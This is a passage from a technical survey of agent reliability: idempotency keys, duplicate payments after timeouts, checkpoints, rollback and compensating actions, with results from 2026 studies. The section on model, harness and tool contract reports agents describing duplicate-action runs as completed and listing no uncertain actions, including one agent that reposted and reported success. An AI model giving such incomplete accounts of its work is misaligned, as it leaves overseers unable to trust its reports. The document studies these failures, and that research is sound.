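The comparison is somewhat unfair to the million-step system, because its harness also rejected any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. A similar count of the checkers would have caught most of the boards that o4-mini miscopied, and Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might prevent the error. But a validity check like the harness's catches only answers that are visibly impossible, so it would miss the billing agent's mistaken $12,000 charge.

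LEAD has a similar weakness. It looks ahead only when the first answers disagree, so it can miss a mistake they share. With 17 checkers a side, GPT-5.2's first answers agreed on a wrong move so often that the researchers had to raise the number of first answers to 70. With that change, GPT-5.2 solved 80% of the puzzles, using about 44 million tokens for each 323-move attempt.

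## Making repeated actions safe

Voting can settle which charge the billing agent should send, but the network can still lose the request or the reply. Suppose the harness sends the payment service a request to charge the first customer $120 and gets no reply before its time limit. The request may never have arrived, the service may have charged the customer but lost contact before confirming, or the request may be waiting in a queue and go through a minute later. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases.

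When an agent doesn't know whether a customer's charge went through, any next step may be wrong. If it sends the request again, the customer may pay twice. If it assumes the charge succeeded, the customer may never pay, and if it issues a refund as a precaution, it may return money that nobody took. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) treats these as three reactions to one problem, an unknown outcome. Databases that share a transaction have this problem only temporarily, because they run a recovery protocol that settles what happened. An outside tool runs no such protocol, so the outcome stays unknown unless the tool offers a way to find out.

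The same model can respond differently to the same error in different runs. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a task in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers through the payment app Venmo. The first payment went through but returned a server error. In one run, the agent looked up its payments, found the $200 and moved on to the next person. In another, it paid the same coworker again. Both runs passed all eleven of the task's automatic checks, which tested who had received money and whether each payment was $200.

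### When a retry is justified

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, give a rule for judging a retry by what the agent knew, whether or not it turned out well. A retry is justified if either of two conditions holds:

- the service guarantees that the repeated request cannot have a second effect, or
- in every situation that fits the evidence, the first attempt has ended and had no effect.

Finding no charges for the customer does not meet the second condition, because the agent's request may still be in the queue. The table applies the rule to the billing job and shows how many times the customer pays.

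| Agent's next action | Request lost | Request still in the queue | Charge made, reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the request under the same key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeats it under a new key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Does not repeat it | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the top row is right in every column. It depends on an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeat.

### Idempotent actions, conditional writes and keys

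An action is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is idempotent, and so is refunding a charge in full if the service blocks a second refund. Charging a card, sending an email and adding a database row are not idempotent.

A conditional write makes some changes safe to repeat. For example, the agent asks the database to mark an invoice as paid only if its status is still "due". If the first request succeeded, the status is no longer "due", so the database rejects the second. This works only if the service stores some state that it can check. A rejection shows that the invoice has changed, but something other than the agent's first request may have changed it.

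Idempotency keys cover the remaining cases. The harness attaches an identifier, called the key, to the charge request, and the service stores it with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without charging again. Stripe, a payment company whose keys many developers treat as the standard, also compares the details of the two requests and returns an error if they differ.

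Engineers describe the aim as exactly-once, meaning that every required effect happens and none happens twice. The Amazon Web Services guide *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* notes that performing an action at most once or at least once is fairly simple. A client that sends one request and never retries gets at-most-once behavior, and a client that retries until it receives a reply gets at-least-once. Retrying with the same key each time provides both guarantees.

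### One key for each intended action

A key prevents a duplicate charge only if the retry uses the same key, so a key made from the current time or a random number is useless if the harness generates a new one for each attempt. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends computing the key from the workflow's identifier, the type of task and the body of the request. That works for ordinary programs, which repeat a request exactly, but a language model may describe a charge as "March invoice" the first time and "Invoice for March" the second, which would produce different keys.

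Keys computed from content can also cause separate actions to be treated as repeats. If a customer owes two separate charges of $120, identical requests would share a key and the service would collect only one. The key therefore has to identify the intended action rather than its wording. In the billing job, the harness could create one key for "charge customer 1 in this billing run", save it before sending anything, and attach it to every attempt. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, propose a compromise in which each tool lists the input fields that make up its key. A payment tool could list the customer and invoice number and leave out the free-text description.

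Letting the model pick the key is risky. Liu and colleagues told three OpenAI models that a request had timed out, gave them its original key and explained that only this key would prevent a duplicate. They also showed the models a second, invalid key. When the prompt called the invalid key an "alternative key string", GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest of the three at this task, reused the right key in 39 of 40 decisions. When the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key", Luna reused the right key in only 10 of 40. The other two models chose correctly every time.

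The service must also still have the key stored when the retry arrives. Stripe may delete keys once they are 24 hours old, and treats any request that reuses a deleted key as new. Chargebee, a billing service, recognises repeats for only 30 minutes. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (Sharma, 2026) studies this problem in payment pipelines, programs that process a stream of orders and redo recent work after a crash. In one example with a 45-minute outage, a repeated charge could arrive about an hour and a half after the original, which is within a 24-hour limit but too late for a 30-minute one.

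No single file shows both the key's lifetime and the longest delay. The lifetime is in the provider's documentation, and the delay depends on several settings and on how quickly someone restarts the system. Short tests also miss most cases of the fault. Tests that simulated five-minute outages would have found 15% of the cases in Sharma's collection, and finding all of them required simulating 12 hours.

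### How often agents duplicate an action

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measures how agents handle unknown outcomes in LIMBO, a simulated workplace that Li built with six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Twelve kinds of task combine these services; one, for example, is to charge several customers and then notify the finance team. In the standard version, only billing and one social platform accept keys. Some lookups return information that is two or three minutes out of date, and one platform has no lookup.

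Li planted twelve kinds of fault. Four are timeouts, in which the request never ran, ran but lost its reply, ran 90 seconds later, or ran between 40 seconds and two hours later. Two are server errors, one before the action took effect and one after. In another fault, a batch operation on database rows stops halfway, and in another, the network delivers a request twice but the agent sees an ordinary success. The other four are plain failures, such as an outage, in which nothing happened and the error message makes that clear.

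The experiments covered nine models and 25,930 episodes, each a single attempt at a task. Most episodes ran in a minimal loop, and some ran in one of three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and OpenAI's Codex CLI. A program graded each episode against a complete record of what the services had done. A double charge counted as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it.

Six of the models were at or near the frontier in September 2026. When a request timed out but had gone through, these models duplicated it in only 0.5% of episodes, because they looked up the result before trying again. After a misleading server error, the rate was 8%. The two weaker models with complete results had rates of 18% and 47% for the same two faults.

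The frontier models did much worse when a lookup couldn't reveal the outcome. They duplicated the action in 56% of episodes when the request was still in flight, and in 74% when the network delivered it twice. The second rate mostly reflects the tools, since it was 74% or 75% for eight of the nine models. An agent that sees an ordinary success has no reason to react, so only a key sent in advance or an idempotent action can prevent the duplicate.

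Repeating a delayed request is harder to excuse because the agent sees a timeout, but checking whether the first attempt worked can mislead it. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on LinkedIn. The request timed out, so the agent listed the recent posts, found nothing and posted again. It then finished the other steps and reported the task as completed. The original post appeared 90 seconds after the agent sent it.

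Frontier models duplicated non-idempotent writes more often with a lookup that didn't show delayed requests than with no lookup. The rate was 31% with the lagging lookup and 13% when they had no way to check, compared with 28% when they could check immediately. With no way to check, they usually asked the simulated human operator, who could see what had happened.

### Why checking first cannot guarantee exactly-once

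Li proves that this weakness doesn't depend on the model. When a charge times out at a service without keys, the request may have been lost and will never run, or it may be delayed and will run D minutes later.

1. Suppose the agent follows a policy that always completes the job within T minutes when the request is lost.
2. In that situation, only a new request can complete the job, so the agent must send one within T minutes.
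3. Lookups may lag behind the truth by L minutes. If D is greater than T + L, every lookup the agent makes before sending the new request gives the same result in both situations.
4. The policy depends only on what the agent sees, so the agent also sends a new request when the original is merely delayed.
5. The original then runs as well, and the customer pays twice.

Checking more often doesn't prevent duplicates. An agent that keeps checking for ten minutes before it resends will still duplicate a request that the network delayed for longer than ten minutes plus the lag. The proof leaves two options. The agent can sometimes leave the job unfinished, for example by handing it to a person, or the service can guarantee a maximum delay. With that guarantee, the agent can wait for the maximum delay plus the lag, then check once to find out whether the request went through.

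Li's second proof shows that keys are enough to make a request take effect exactly once. It assumes that the service executes at most one request per key and returns the original result for repeats, and that the agent resends the request with the same key until it gets a reply. Every copy carries that key, including a delayed original or a copy the network made, so at most one takes effect. The agent keeps resending until it gets a reply, so at least one takes effect. For batches, the service must also resume where it left off.

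The experiments agree with both results. Li tested policies that wait for a set time before checking and compared them with a version of LIMBO in which every non-idempotent write accepts a key. In some runs, a small program between the agent and the services, called a "guard", attached keys automatically.

| Policy for delayed requests | Exactly once, 90-second delay | Exactly once, delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average time with the varying delay |
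|---|---|---|---|
| No special policy | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write, with the guard | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

Waiting works well when the delay has a short, known limit, and here it did better than keys. When delays varied widely, even an hour's wait failed in about one episode in six. The percentages depend on the range of delays Li chose, but no fixed wait protects against delays that outlast it.

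Across the planted faults, offering keys on every write cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Agents attached keys in 98% of episodes without being told to. The next table covers the faults where the action took effect, for the four models in this experiment.

| Fault | Duplicates, keys on few writes | Duplicates, keys on every write |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout, reply lost | 9% | 4% |
| Server error after the action | 21% | 6% |
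| Request still in flight | 61% | 9% |
| Batch stopped halfway | 25% | 0% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

The proof applies when every attempt carries the same key, and the remaining duplicates came from agents that broke this rule. When an agent repeated a delayed request under its original key, none of 432 repeats caused a duplicate. In 56 cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68% ended in a duplicate, since a key added later can't protect a request already sent. In two other cases, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both caused a duplicate.

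### Preventing duplicates is not recovery

Even with protection against a second charge, the billing agent may not know whether the first one went through if its computer crashes just after the payment service charges the first customer. It must find out before it can record the charge in the database and report it to the finance team. It can do this through reconciliation, which means comparing its own records with the payment service's and correcting whatever doesn't match.

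Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested the two separately. Xu recorded 96 model responses to 24 constructed cases and replayed them through different versions of one harness, so the model's choices stayed the same in each. The actions added an alert, updated a ticket or moved a case from one status to another. Xu then injected ten kinds of fault, including crashes before and after the action, in 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux.

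Before sending an action, the full version of the harness records it in a permanent ledger and gives it a stable key, which the receiving service uses to recognise repeated requests. After a crash, the harness queries the service to find out what happened. It also seals its records so that it can detect tampering. In 200 trials with crashes or replayed requests, it produced no duplicate actions, while each of three simpler versions produced them in 117 trials. The simpler versions never duplicated a change of case status, because these changes were conditional writes and the service rejected the second attempt.

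Xu then turned off reconciliation but kept the ledger and keys. There were still no duplicates, but after each of 100 crashes that followed a completed action, the harness could not determine whether the action had happened. Without the ledger functions, there were again no duplicates, but the harness had no finished record for any of 170 completed actions and recovered from 200 of 300 faults instead of all 300.

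This seems to conflict with Li's second proof, in which the agent only needs to resend the action under the same key. The difference is that a service like Stripe's returns the original result when a request is repeated, so the agent learns what happened from the retry. Xu's harness doesn't resend an unfinished action, so it needs reconciliation to learn the outcome. Resending under a key like Stripe's also requires the harness to have the key and a record of the intended action after the crash. If it has gone back to an older checkpoint, it may have neither.

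The full harness completed about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one, 3 instead of 21 on Windows and 42 instead of 319 on Linux. Xu didn't measure how much each safeguard contributed to the slowdown, so the effect of keys and reconciliation alone is unknown. On Windows, the median action took about 0.09 seconds longer, which matters little to an agent that waits seconds for each model response, but the difference at the 95th percentile was 1.3 seconds. The harness also doesn't mark an action as finished without a sealed record. When Xu made record writes fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

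The results of 0 or 100% are less impressive than they look because Xu reused a few cases many times in a system built to behave this way. They show that the mechanisms do separate jobs, but they don't measure how often a company's agents would fail.

### Model, harness or tool contract

Using a better model is the simplest way to handle a lost reply, and LIMBO's results support this for that fault. For faults where a lookup could settle the outcome, differences between models accounted for 53% of the variation in duplicates that Li's analysis could explain. Differences between tool contracts, which set out what each service promises about repeats and lookups, accounted for 30%. But the good results depended partly on an instruction to perform every action exactly once. When Li removed that instruction for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a lookup could settle and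 from 58% to 71% for delayed requests.

For delayed and doubled requests together, contracts accounted for 81% of the explained variation and models for 8%. Pooling the two understates how much the model matters, because no model can react to a doubled request. On delayed requests alone, the frontier models' duplicate rates ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. In one run, GPT-6 Astra asked the operator instead of posting again, which is the right choice for an action without a key.

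However, agents' reports are an unreliable way to detect duplicates. Of the 1,279 episodes with a duplicate in Li's main experiment, agents reported 90% as completed, and in 80% they also listed no action as uncertain. Many of these agents had received no sign of trouble, so they were not necessarily careless, but a person relying on their reports would not know about a duplicate such as a customer paying twice.

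The harness can do some of the checking. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) wrapped a small Google model's tool calls in a program that looks up the result before it retries. With frequent faults, the share of runs with duplicates in a customer sign-up task fell from 72% to 20%. In a separate comparison, checking without retrying did about as well, so most of the benefit came from not retrying blindly. The study had only 25 runs per setting, and its baseline agent had instructions to retry without checking. Li's version of the same idea barely changed the results of frontier models, which already check.

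A harness can also cause duplicate actions. When Li added automatic retries, the share of episodes with every action done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because each lost reply led to a duplicate before the model saw an error. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* explains that the company's Ruby library also retries automatically, but sends a key that makes the repeat harmless. Li's guard also had an unexpected side effect. Once told that the guard would check before any retry, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator less often, and its duplicate rate on delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

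The three production harnesses and the minimal loop had duplicate rates between 26% and 30%. Li concludes that the harness barely matters, but the comparison shows only that current harnesses behave alike. Without keys, even a guard that could detect every delayed request achieved exactly-once execution in only 87% of episodes, because it could not prevent duplicates when a request was delivered twice. With keys on every write and a guard to attach them, the figure was 99%.

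The evidence therefore favours having the service enforce the guarantee and the harness manage the idempotency keys. Only the service can refuse a second charge when two copies of a request arrive. The harness is better suited than the model to create, save and reuse the key, because models sometimes omit or change it. The model still has to decide which actions the task requires, and a key cannot prevent a single charge for the wrong amount. The case for keys on every write rests on simulated services and on experiments that Li added after registering the original plan, but the proofs do not depend on either.

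Many tools do not yet support this design. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers label a tool's calls as safe to repeat, but the label supplies no key and nothing enforces it. In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools in the protocol's official registry. One publisher had supplied 45% of them, all with the same set of labels filled in. Of the rest, 47% had no labels. Some tools may accept keys even though their labels don't mention it, but an agent would have to learn this one tool at a time.

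Even a protocol designed for purchases can guarantee that repeated requests are safe in one version but not in another. According to *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), the ordinary web interface of the ACP protocol requires a key to complete a checkout, but the MCP version makes the key optional, so a replayed request can repeat the payment and the order. If a tool takes no key, the agent can wait out a documented maximum delay, ask someone who can see the service's records, or leave the action undone.

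## Going back: checkpoints, rollback and compensating actions

Idempotency keys don't help when the billing agent charges a customer the wrong amount. Engineers can either return the system to a state saved before the mistake or take a new action that offsets it, such as a refund. Database engineers have used both methods for decades, but both are harder to apply to agents, which choose their steps as they go and often change systems that nobody can restore.

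### Transactions, logs and sagas

A transaction is a group of changes that a database treats as a single change. If the billing agent adds three rows in one transaction and the database rejects the third, it also removes the first two. Theo Härder and Andreas Reuter named the guarantees of a transaction ACID in 1983. Atomicity means either all the changes happen or none do, and consistency means the result obeys the database's rules. Isolation means transactions running at the same time don't interfere with one another. Durability means once a transaction commits, making its changes final, those changes survive a crash.

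A database provides these guarantees with a write-ahead log. Before it changes a row, it records the old and new values in permanent storage. After a crash, it uses the log to repeat the changes of committed transactions and reverse those of unfinished ones. Regular checkpoints let it do this without rereading the whole log. A rollback returns a system to an earlier state and discards what it has done since.

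Transactions work best when they are short, because a database may have to keep other users away from the affected rows until a transaction ends. For long jobs, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga in 1987. A saga splits a job into short transactions, T1 to Tn, which commit one at a time, and pairs them with compensating transactions, C1, C2 and so on. If all goes well, the system runs

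T1, T2, …, Tn

If the job fails after the first j transactions, the system works backwards through the compensations:

T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C1

In a saga, a travel company might reserve a flight and a hotel, then find that no car is available. It would cancel the hotel and then the flight. A saga gives up isolation, so other customers may have found the hotel full before the cancellation. The company may also have to pay a cancellation fee.

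Both designs assume that programmers know in advance what a job consists of. An agent chooses its steps during the run, so nobody can write compensating actions for the whole job beforehand, and each tool has to come with its own. Consistency is also harder to define. A database can reject a row with a missing field, but it will accept a wrong amount. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) therefore redefines consistency for agents so that the steps may vary from run to run, but the committed result must satisfy the task and agree with the evidence. Unlike checking a database rule, checking this requires judgement.

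### What a checkpoint is worth

Suppose an agent must complete 500 steps and gets each one right with probability 0.99. If a perfect check comes only at the end, and the agent starts again whenever it fails, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.99^500, or 0.66%. The agent needs 152 attempts on average, and the expected work is

500 / 0.99^500 ≈ 76,000 steps

With a check and a checkpoint every 20 steps, a mistake costs only the current block. A block succeeds with probability 0.99^20, or 82%, so the expected work for all 25 blocks is

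500 / 0.99^20 ≈ 611 steps

In general, a job of N steps split into blocks of m takes N / p^m steps on average, including retries. The exponent is now the length of a block instead of the length of the job, so doubling the length of the job only doubles the work.

If checks cost nothing, the agent should check after every step. If each check costs as much as c steps, the expected work becomes

N × (1 + c/m) / p^m

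The table gives the result for the 500-step job.

| Steps per block | Free checks | Check costs 5 steps | Check costs 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 505 | 3,030 | 10,606 |
| 5 | 526 | 1,052 | 2,629 |
| 20 | 611 | 764 | 1,223 |
| 50 | 826 | 909 | 1,157 |
| 100 | 1,366 | 1,434 | 1,639 |
| 500 | 76,000 | 77,000 | 79,000 |

The work is smallest when m × (m + c) = c / −ln(p). At p = 0.99, the best block is about 20 steps long if a check takes as much work as five steps, and about 36 if it takes as much as twenty. A more reliable agent needs fewer checks. At p = 0.999, the best block for a five-step check is 68 steps long.

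Checks that miss errors do more damage than checks that use a lot of resources. If checks miss one in ten bad blocks, the agent still finishes after about 600 steps, but the result is correct only 58% of the time. Checking after every step would raise that only to 60%, because the agent makes about five mistakes in 500 steps however the steps are grouped, and an average of about 0.5 go undetected. Reducing the miss rate to one in a hundred would raise the success rate to 95%. A missed error also becomes part of the next checkpoint, so a system that keeps only its latest checkpoint can no longer return to a correct state.

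The formula also assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. That is reasonable for random slips, but an agent that mistakes cents for dollars will probably repeat the error when it rereads the same file. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs they examined.

### Effects that have already left

A rollback can undo changes to an agent's notes and files, but it doesn't reverse a payment the agent has already made. Researchers who study crash recovery call this the output commit problem. The usual solution is to delay each output until the system can guarantee that it will never have to roll back to a point before that output. For an ordinary program, saving a log is enough, because the program can use it to rebuild the state that produced the output. An agent may also have to roll back because it made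 a bad decision, which a saved log can't rule out, so its outputs have to wait until a person or an automated check has reviewed the work behind them.

Some actions have to run before the transaction commits. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a trip and emails a confirmation. The agent needs real replies from the airline and the hotel to continue, so Atomix makes the reservations immediately and cancels them if the job fails. It holds the email until the transaction commits and meanwhile reports to the agent that the email is queued. Changes to local files can also wait, so Atomix may store them and apply them at commit.

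The billing job divides in a similar way. The summary email can wait until a check has compared the charges with the file. The charges can't all wait until the end if each database row has to include a receipt number, because the number doesn't exist until the customer has paid. The harness can check each amount before it sends the charge, but after that its only remedy is a refund.

### How agent systems go back

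Researchers have paid little attention to recovery in agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. These works concentrate on storing and retrieving that information, and the survey calls rollback "the rarest capability".

In *GOEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued early for building undo into the software that carries out an agent's actions. They reasoned that people can judge the result of an action more easily than they can review the code for it beforehand. Reviewing afterward is only acceptable if a bad result can be reversed or limited. The software could delete a Slack message the agent had sent, or copy an email before deleting it. Saving the state after every action would add too much overhead, so they suggested grouping actions and saving only at commit points. Where an action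 can't be undone, they would limit the agent's permissions, for example by letting it read email but not send it. In 2025, Chang and Geng's SagaLLM adapted the saga to plans that several agents carry out together.

Later systems differ in what they restore, hold back and compensate for. The table includes Atomix, Agentic Transaction and three other systems. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) returns coding agents to earlier points in their work. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) stages an agent's changes before they take effect. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) rolls back one part of a job at a time.

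| System | Restores | Holds back | Compensates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoEX | State saved at commit points | Nothing, but limits permissions | Actions with an undo |
| Agentic Transaction | Workspace and memory | Workspace changes, until they pass a check | Proposed, not tested |
| Atomix | Nothing directly; discards stored changes | Stored changes, emails, transfers | Reservations, database writes |
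| Cordon | Workspace files | External actions | Keeps records for later compensation |
| DART | One failed part of a job | Nothing | Nothing; refuses some rollbacks |
| AgentRewind | Conversation and workspace files | Nothing | Nothing |

### Restoring the conversation and the files together

A coding agent's state is partly in the model's context and partly in the files. AgentRewind saves both before each decision the model makes. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point from a list of summaries and writes a note about what it has learned. The harness restores the files and the conversation to that point and adds the note.

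One test task was to repair a software library that reads astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files. Six of the files were deliberately malformed and had to stay that way. An agent without rewind repaired the library but ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six files with valid images. It later made new malformed files, but they didn't match the originals. A second agent restarted from the beginning after each failure, which restored the files but discarded the finished repairs. None of its 26 new attempts met every requirement. The agent with AgentRewind made the same mistake as the first agent, returned to the point just before the mistake, and finished the task.

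Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4, and then removed its parts one at a time.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewind | 62% |
| Full AgentRewind | 88% |
| Restores the files but not the conversation | 66% |
| Restores both, but adds no note | 51% |
| Restores the conversation but not the files | 44% |

The last two versions did worse than an agent that never went back. If an agent's conversation is rolled back but its files are not, it works from a false description of its environment. Without a note, an agent has no record of what it has already tried, so it may well repeat the same mistake.

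These results matter for products that restore files and task history separately. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), the coding agent Cline lets a user restore either or both. Hermes, another agent, saves the files before writing to them or running a command it classifies as destructive. A user may have a good reason to restore only one, but an agent working alone would need some indication that the files and history no longer match.

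The gain from 62% to 88% probably overstates the benefit for ordinary work. Zhuang and colleagues built the tasks around operations that destroy information, such as rewriting a project's history. The agent also had a reliable check, because a program identified the requirement it had missed after each failed submission. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an independent set of command-line tasks, AgentRewind raised success from 79% to 83%. In another test, on 50 runs that were already stuck, rewinding rescued 30%, compared with 8% when the agent continued without rewinding.

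### Keeping unchecked work separate

Going back is simpler if unchecked work never mixes with finished work. Sun and colleagues built a data-analysis agent that collects evidence, runs code and checks the result in each cycle. If the result passes, the agent adds it to a workspace it never deletes from. If the result fails, the agent retries up to twice, and the failed attempt stays out of both the workspace and the agent's memory.

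On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, the agent scored 74.6% with the model Qwen3.5, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code running the same model. With GLM-5.2, the difference was only three points. The two harnesses differ in many ways, so a test that changed one feature is more informative. When the researchers let failed steps write to the workspace and memory, the score on environmental data fell from 90% to 78%. The drop supports the idea that leftovers from failed attempts cause new failures, but the test covered only one of the six subject areas, and scores on individual tasks varied a lot between runs. The tasks involve no payments or messages, so they don't test compensating actions.

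Cordon applies the same principle to files. It sends every write and deletion to a shadow copy, where the changes look real to the agent. The real workspace changes only at commit, and a rollback discards the shadow copy.

Chen and colleagues compared Cordon's rollback with Git, the version-control system most programmers use, on five scripted failures with three trials each. Cordon's rollback left no differences from the original workspace, and work could resume in all 15 trials. Git's restore and reset commands left a median of 73 differences because they ignore files that Git isn't tracking, and work couldn't resume in any trial. When the untracked files were also deleted, work could resume in 12 trials. The other three failed because the agent had changed file permissions that Git didn't restore. The test is small, but it shows that a rollback recovers only what the checkpoint recorded.

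Discarding the shadow copy took about four milliseconds. Most of the overhead came earlier, from preparing for a possible failure. In a separate test on complete tasks, Cordon's record-keeping and checks took 22% to 23% of the running time, excluding time spent waiting for approvals.

### Holding effects back until commit

Atomix compares holding an email back with trying to recover after sending it. In 500 trials, an agent prepared an email, and then an event such as a timeout or the failure of another step should have stopped it from being sent.

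| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Replay from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email in the wrong category | 300 |

The saga failed because no compensation can unsend an email, and the checkpoint failed because retried steps sent it again. Every method delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of trials where sending was correct, so Atomix did not reach zero by blocking everything. Two other methods that hold emails back also reached zero but needed more code for each tool. The last row of the table shows how much the result depends on the person who describes each tool to Atomix.

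For ordinary faults, replaying from a checkpoint worked about as well as holding effects back with Atomix. Mohammadi and colleagues gave an agent customer-service tasks and made 30% of its tool calls fail. The agent finished 17 of 30 tasks without leftover or duplicate effects using Atomix, and 16 using checkpoint replay. With six other methods, it finished between 0 and 2. Holding effects back therefore helps mainly with actions the agent can't reverse.

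Atomix also isolates agents that share records. A transaction can commit only after all earlier transactions on the same records have closed, and it must restart if another transaction has changed something it read. In a simulation where four agents tried to cancel and modify the same orders, about five conflicting changes got through per run without transactions, and none got through in 100 runs with Atomix.

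A commit that releases several irreversible effects still can't be atomic. If the email goes out and a bank transfer then fails permanently, no software on the agent's side can unsend the email or force the transfer through. In that case, Atomix stops and reports what went out. After a crash, Cordon won't resend an action that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete, and it refers half-executed commands to a person.

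### When later work depends on the mistake

Rolling back one part of a job can leave later parts depending on something that no longer exists. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reads people's calendars to find a meeting time and then sends invitations. If the agent discovers that the calendar data was out of date, the software lets it roll back the first part and run it again, but the invitations still give the old time.

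Before rolling back, DART identifies the part of the job that failed and checks that part's checkpoints, starting with the latest. It rejects a checkpoint if rolling back to it would discard output that later committed work has used, or would go back past an effect that the developers marked as final. If no checkpoint is acceptable, it reruns the whole job.

The tests covered navigation, scheduling and equipment diagnosis. When later work had already committed, DART recovered by repeating one or two steps, while starting over required repeating 16 to 29. Returning to the start of the failed part did not work in any of the three domains. A broader kind of checkpoint worked in navigation and diagnosis, but repeated four or five steps. The checkpoints in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, failed in the scheduling case but worked in navigation.

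DART requires people to define the parts of the job, their outputs and their irreversible effects beforehand, and it responds only to visible failures such as timeouts. A full rerun, which Yang and colleagues treat as the safe fallback, is safe only if the job has not yet changed anything outside itself. In the calendar example, a rerun would send everyone a second invitation.

### New requests after a restore

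After a restore, an agent's model generates its requests again, and tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change the text even at the most predictable settings. If the agent also attaches a new key, Li's guarantee against duplicates no longer holds.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 to Bob under a reference number it has made up. The agent crashes while confirming the receipt, and the harness restores it to a point before the transfer. The agent then makes the transfer again with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a separate payment. Bob receives $1,000, and both payments look legitimate in the bank's records.

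They reproduced this with Claude Code, running the open model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. The researchers placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the experiment shows that the fault can occur but not how often. They also found reports of related problems, including repeated charges and emails, across 12 agent frameworks and tools. Google warns in its framework's documentation that rewinding a session does not undo effects on outside systems.

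Durable-execution engines such as Temporal, which companies already use to run long business processes, partly solve this problem. These engines save the result of each completed step. After a crash, they run the program again and supply the saved results instead of repeating the steps. This works if the program makes the same choices each time, so an agent's log must include the model's responses as well as the tools' replies. AgentRewind works this way for the part of the run that it keeps, so it doesn't call the model or the tools again for those steps.

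That kind of replay is enough after a crash, but not when the agent goes back to make a different decision. The discarded part of the run may include a real charge, which the model may request again in different words. The record of committed effects must therefore survive the rollback. Zheng and colleagues propose a log that a second language model consults after a restore. If a new request has the same purpose as an old one, the system returns the logged reply instead of sending the request. If the amount or recipient differs, the system blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work.

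Zheng and colleagues have not yet built this system. The second model could mistake a separate charge for a repeat. Giving each intended action its own key avoids most of this guesswork, as long as the harness stores the key where the rollback can't affect it.

Suppose the billing agent charges the first customer $120, finds a mistake in the database and goes back to a checkpoint from before the charge. The harness should restore the rows and the agent's notes, but keep the receipt and its key, adding both to the restored notes. If the agent requests the charge again, the harness can return the original receipt. If the agent then works out that the customer owed only $100, it needs to issue a $20 refund as a new action with its own key.

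## Whether errors are noticed in time to go back

A harness can restore a checkpoint in milliseconds, but only after someone notices that the run went wrong. In the billing job, the agent or the harness needs a reason to doubt the $12,000 charge, and then needs to know when the error began. If the agent misread the file in step 1 and the harness returns only to the start of step 2, the wrong amounts are still in the agent's notes. The arithmetic that made checkpoints look so effective relied on a check that catches nearly every bad block of steps, so recovery designs can work that well only if such checks exist.

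### What agents do after a first mistake

In September 2026, Rahman and colleagues, from UCLA, New York University and Google, published a study of 2,518 agent trajectories. The agents worked at a command line in 1,851 of them, fixed reported faults in real software in 565, and analysed biological data in 102. Most of the agents ran on models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers released 1,423 of the labelled trajectories as a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

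A step counted as an error only if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led the task away from a solution. Reading a file, for example, didn't count because it changed nothing. Two people independently looked for the first error in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two, corrected for chance, was 0.77 on whether a run contained an error and 0.73 on which step was the first error.

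Agents recovered, meaning they still completed the task, in 30.5% of the runs where they made a mistake. To measure whether agents noticed their mistakes, a language model checked their later reasoning for any acknowledgement that something had gone wrong. It found none in 38.5% of runs. Agents that did notice had usually seen an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

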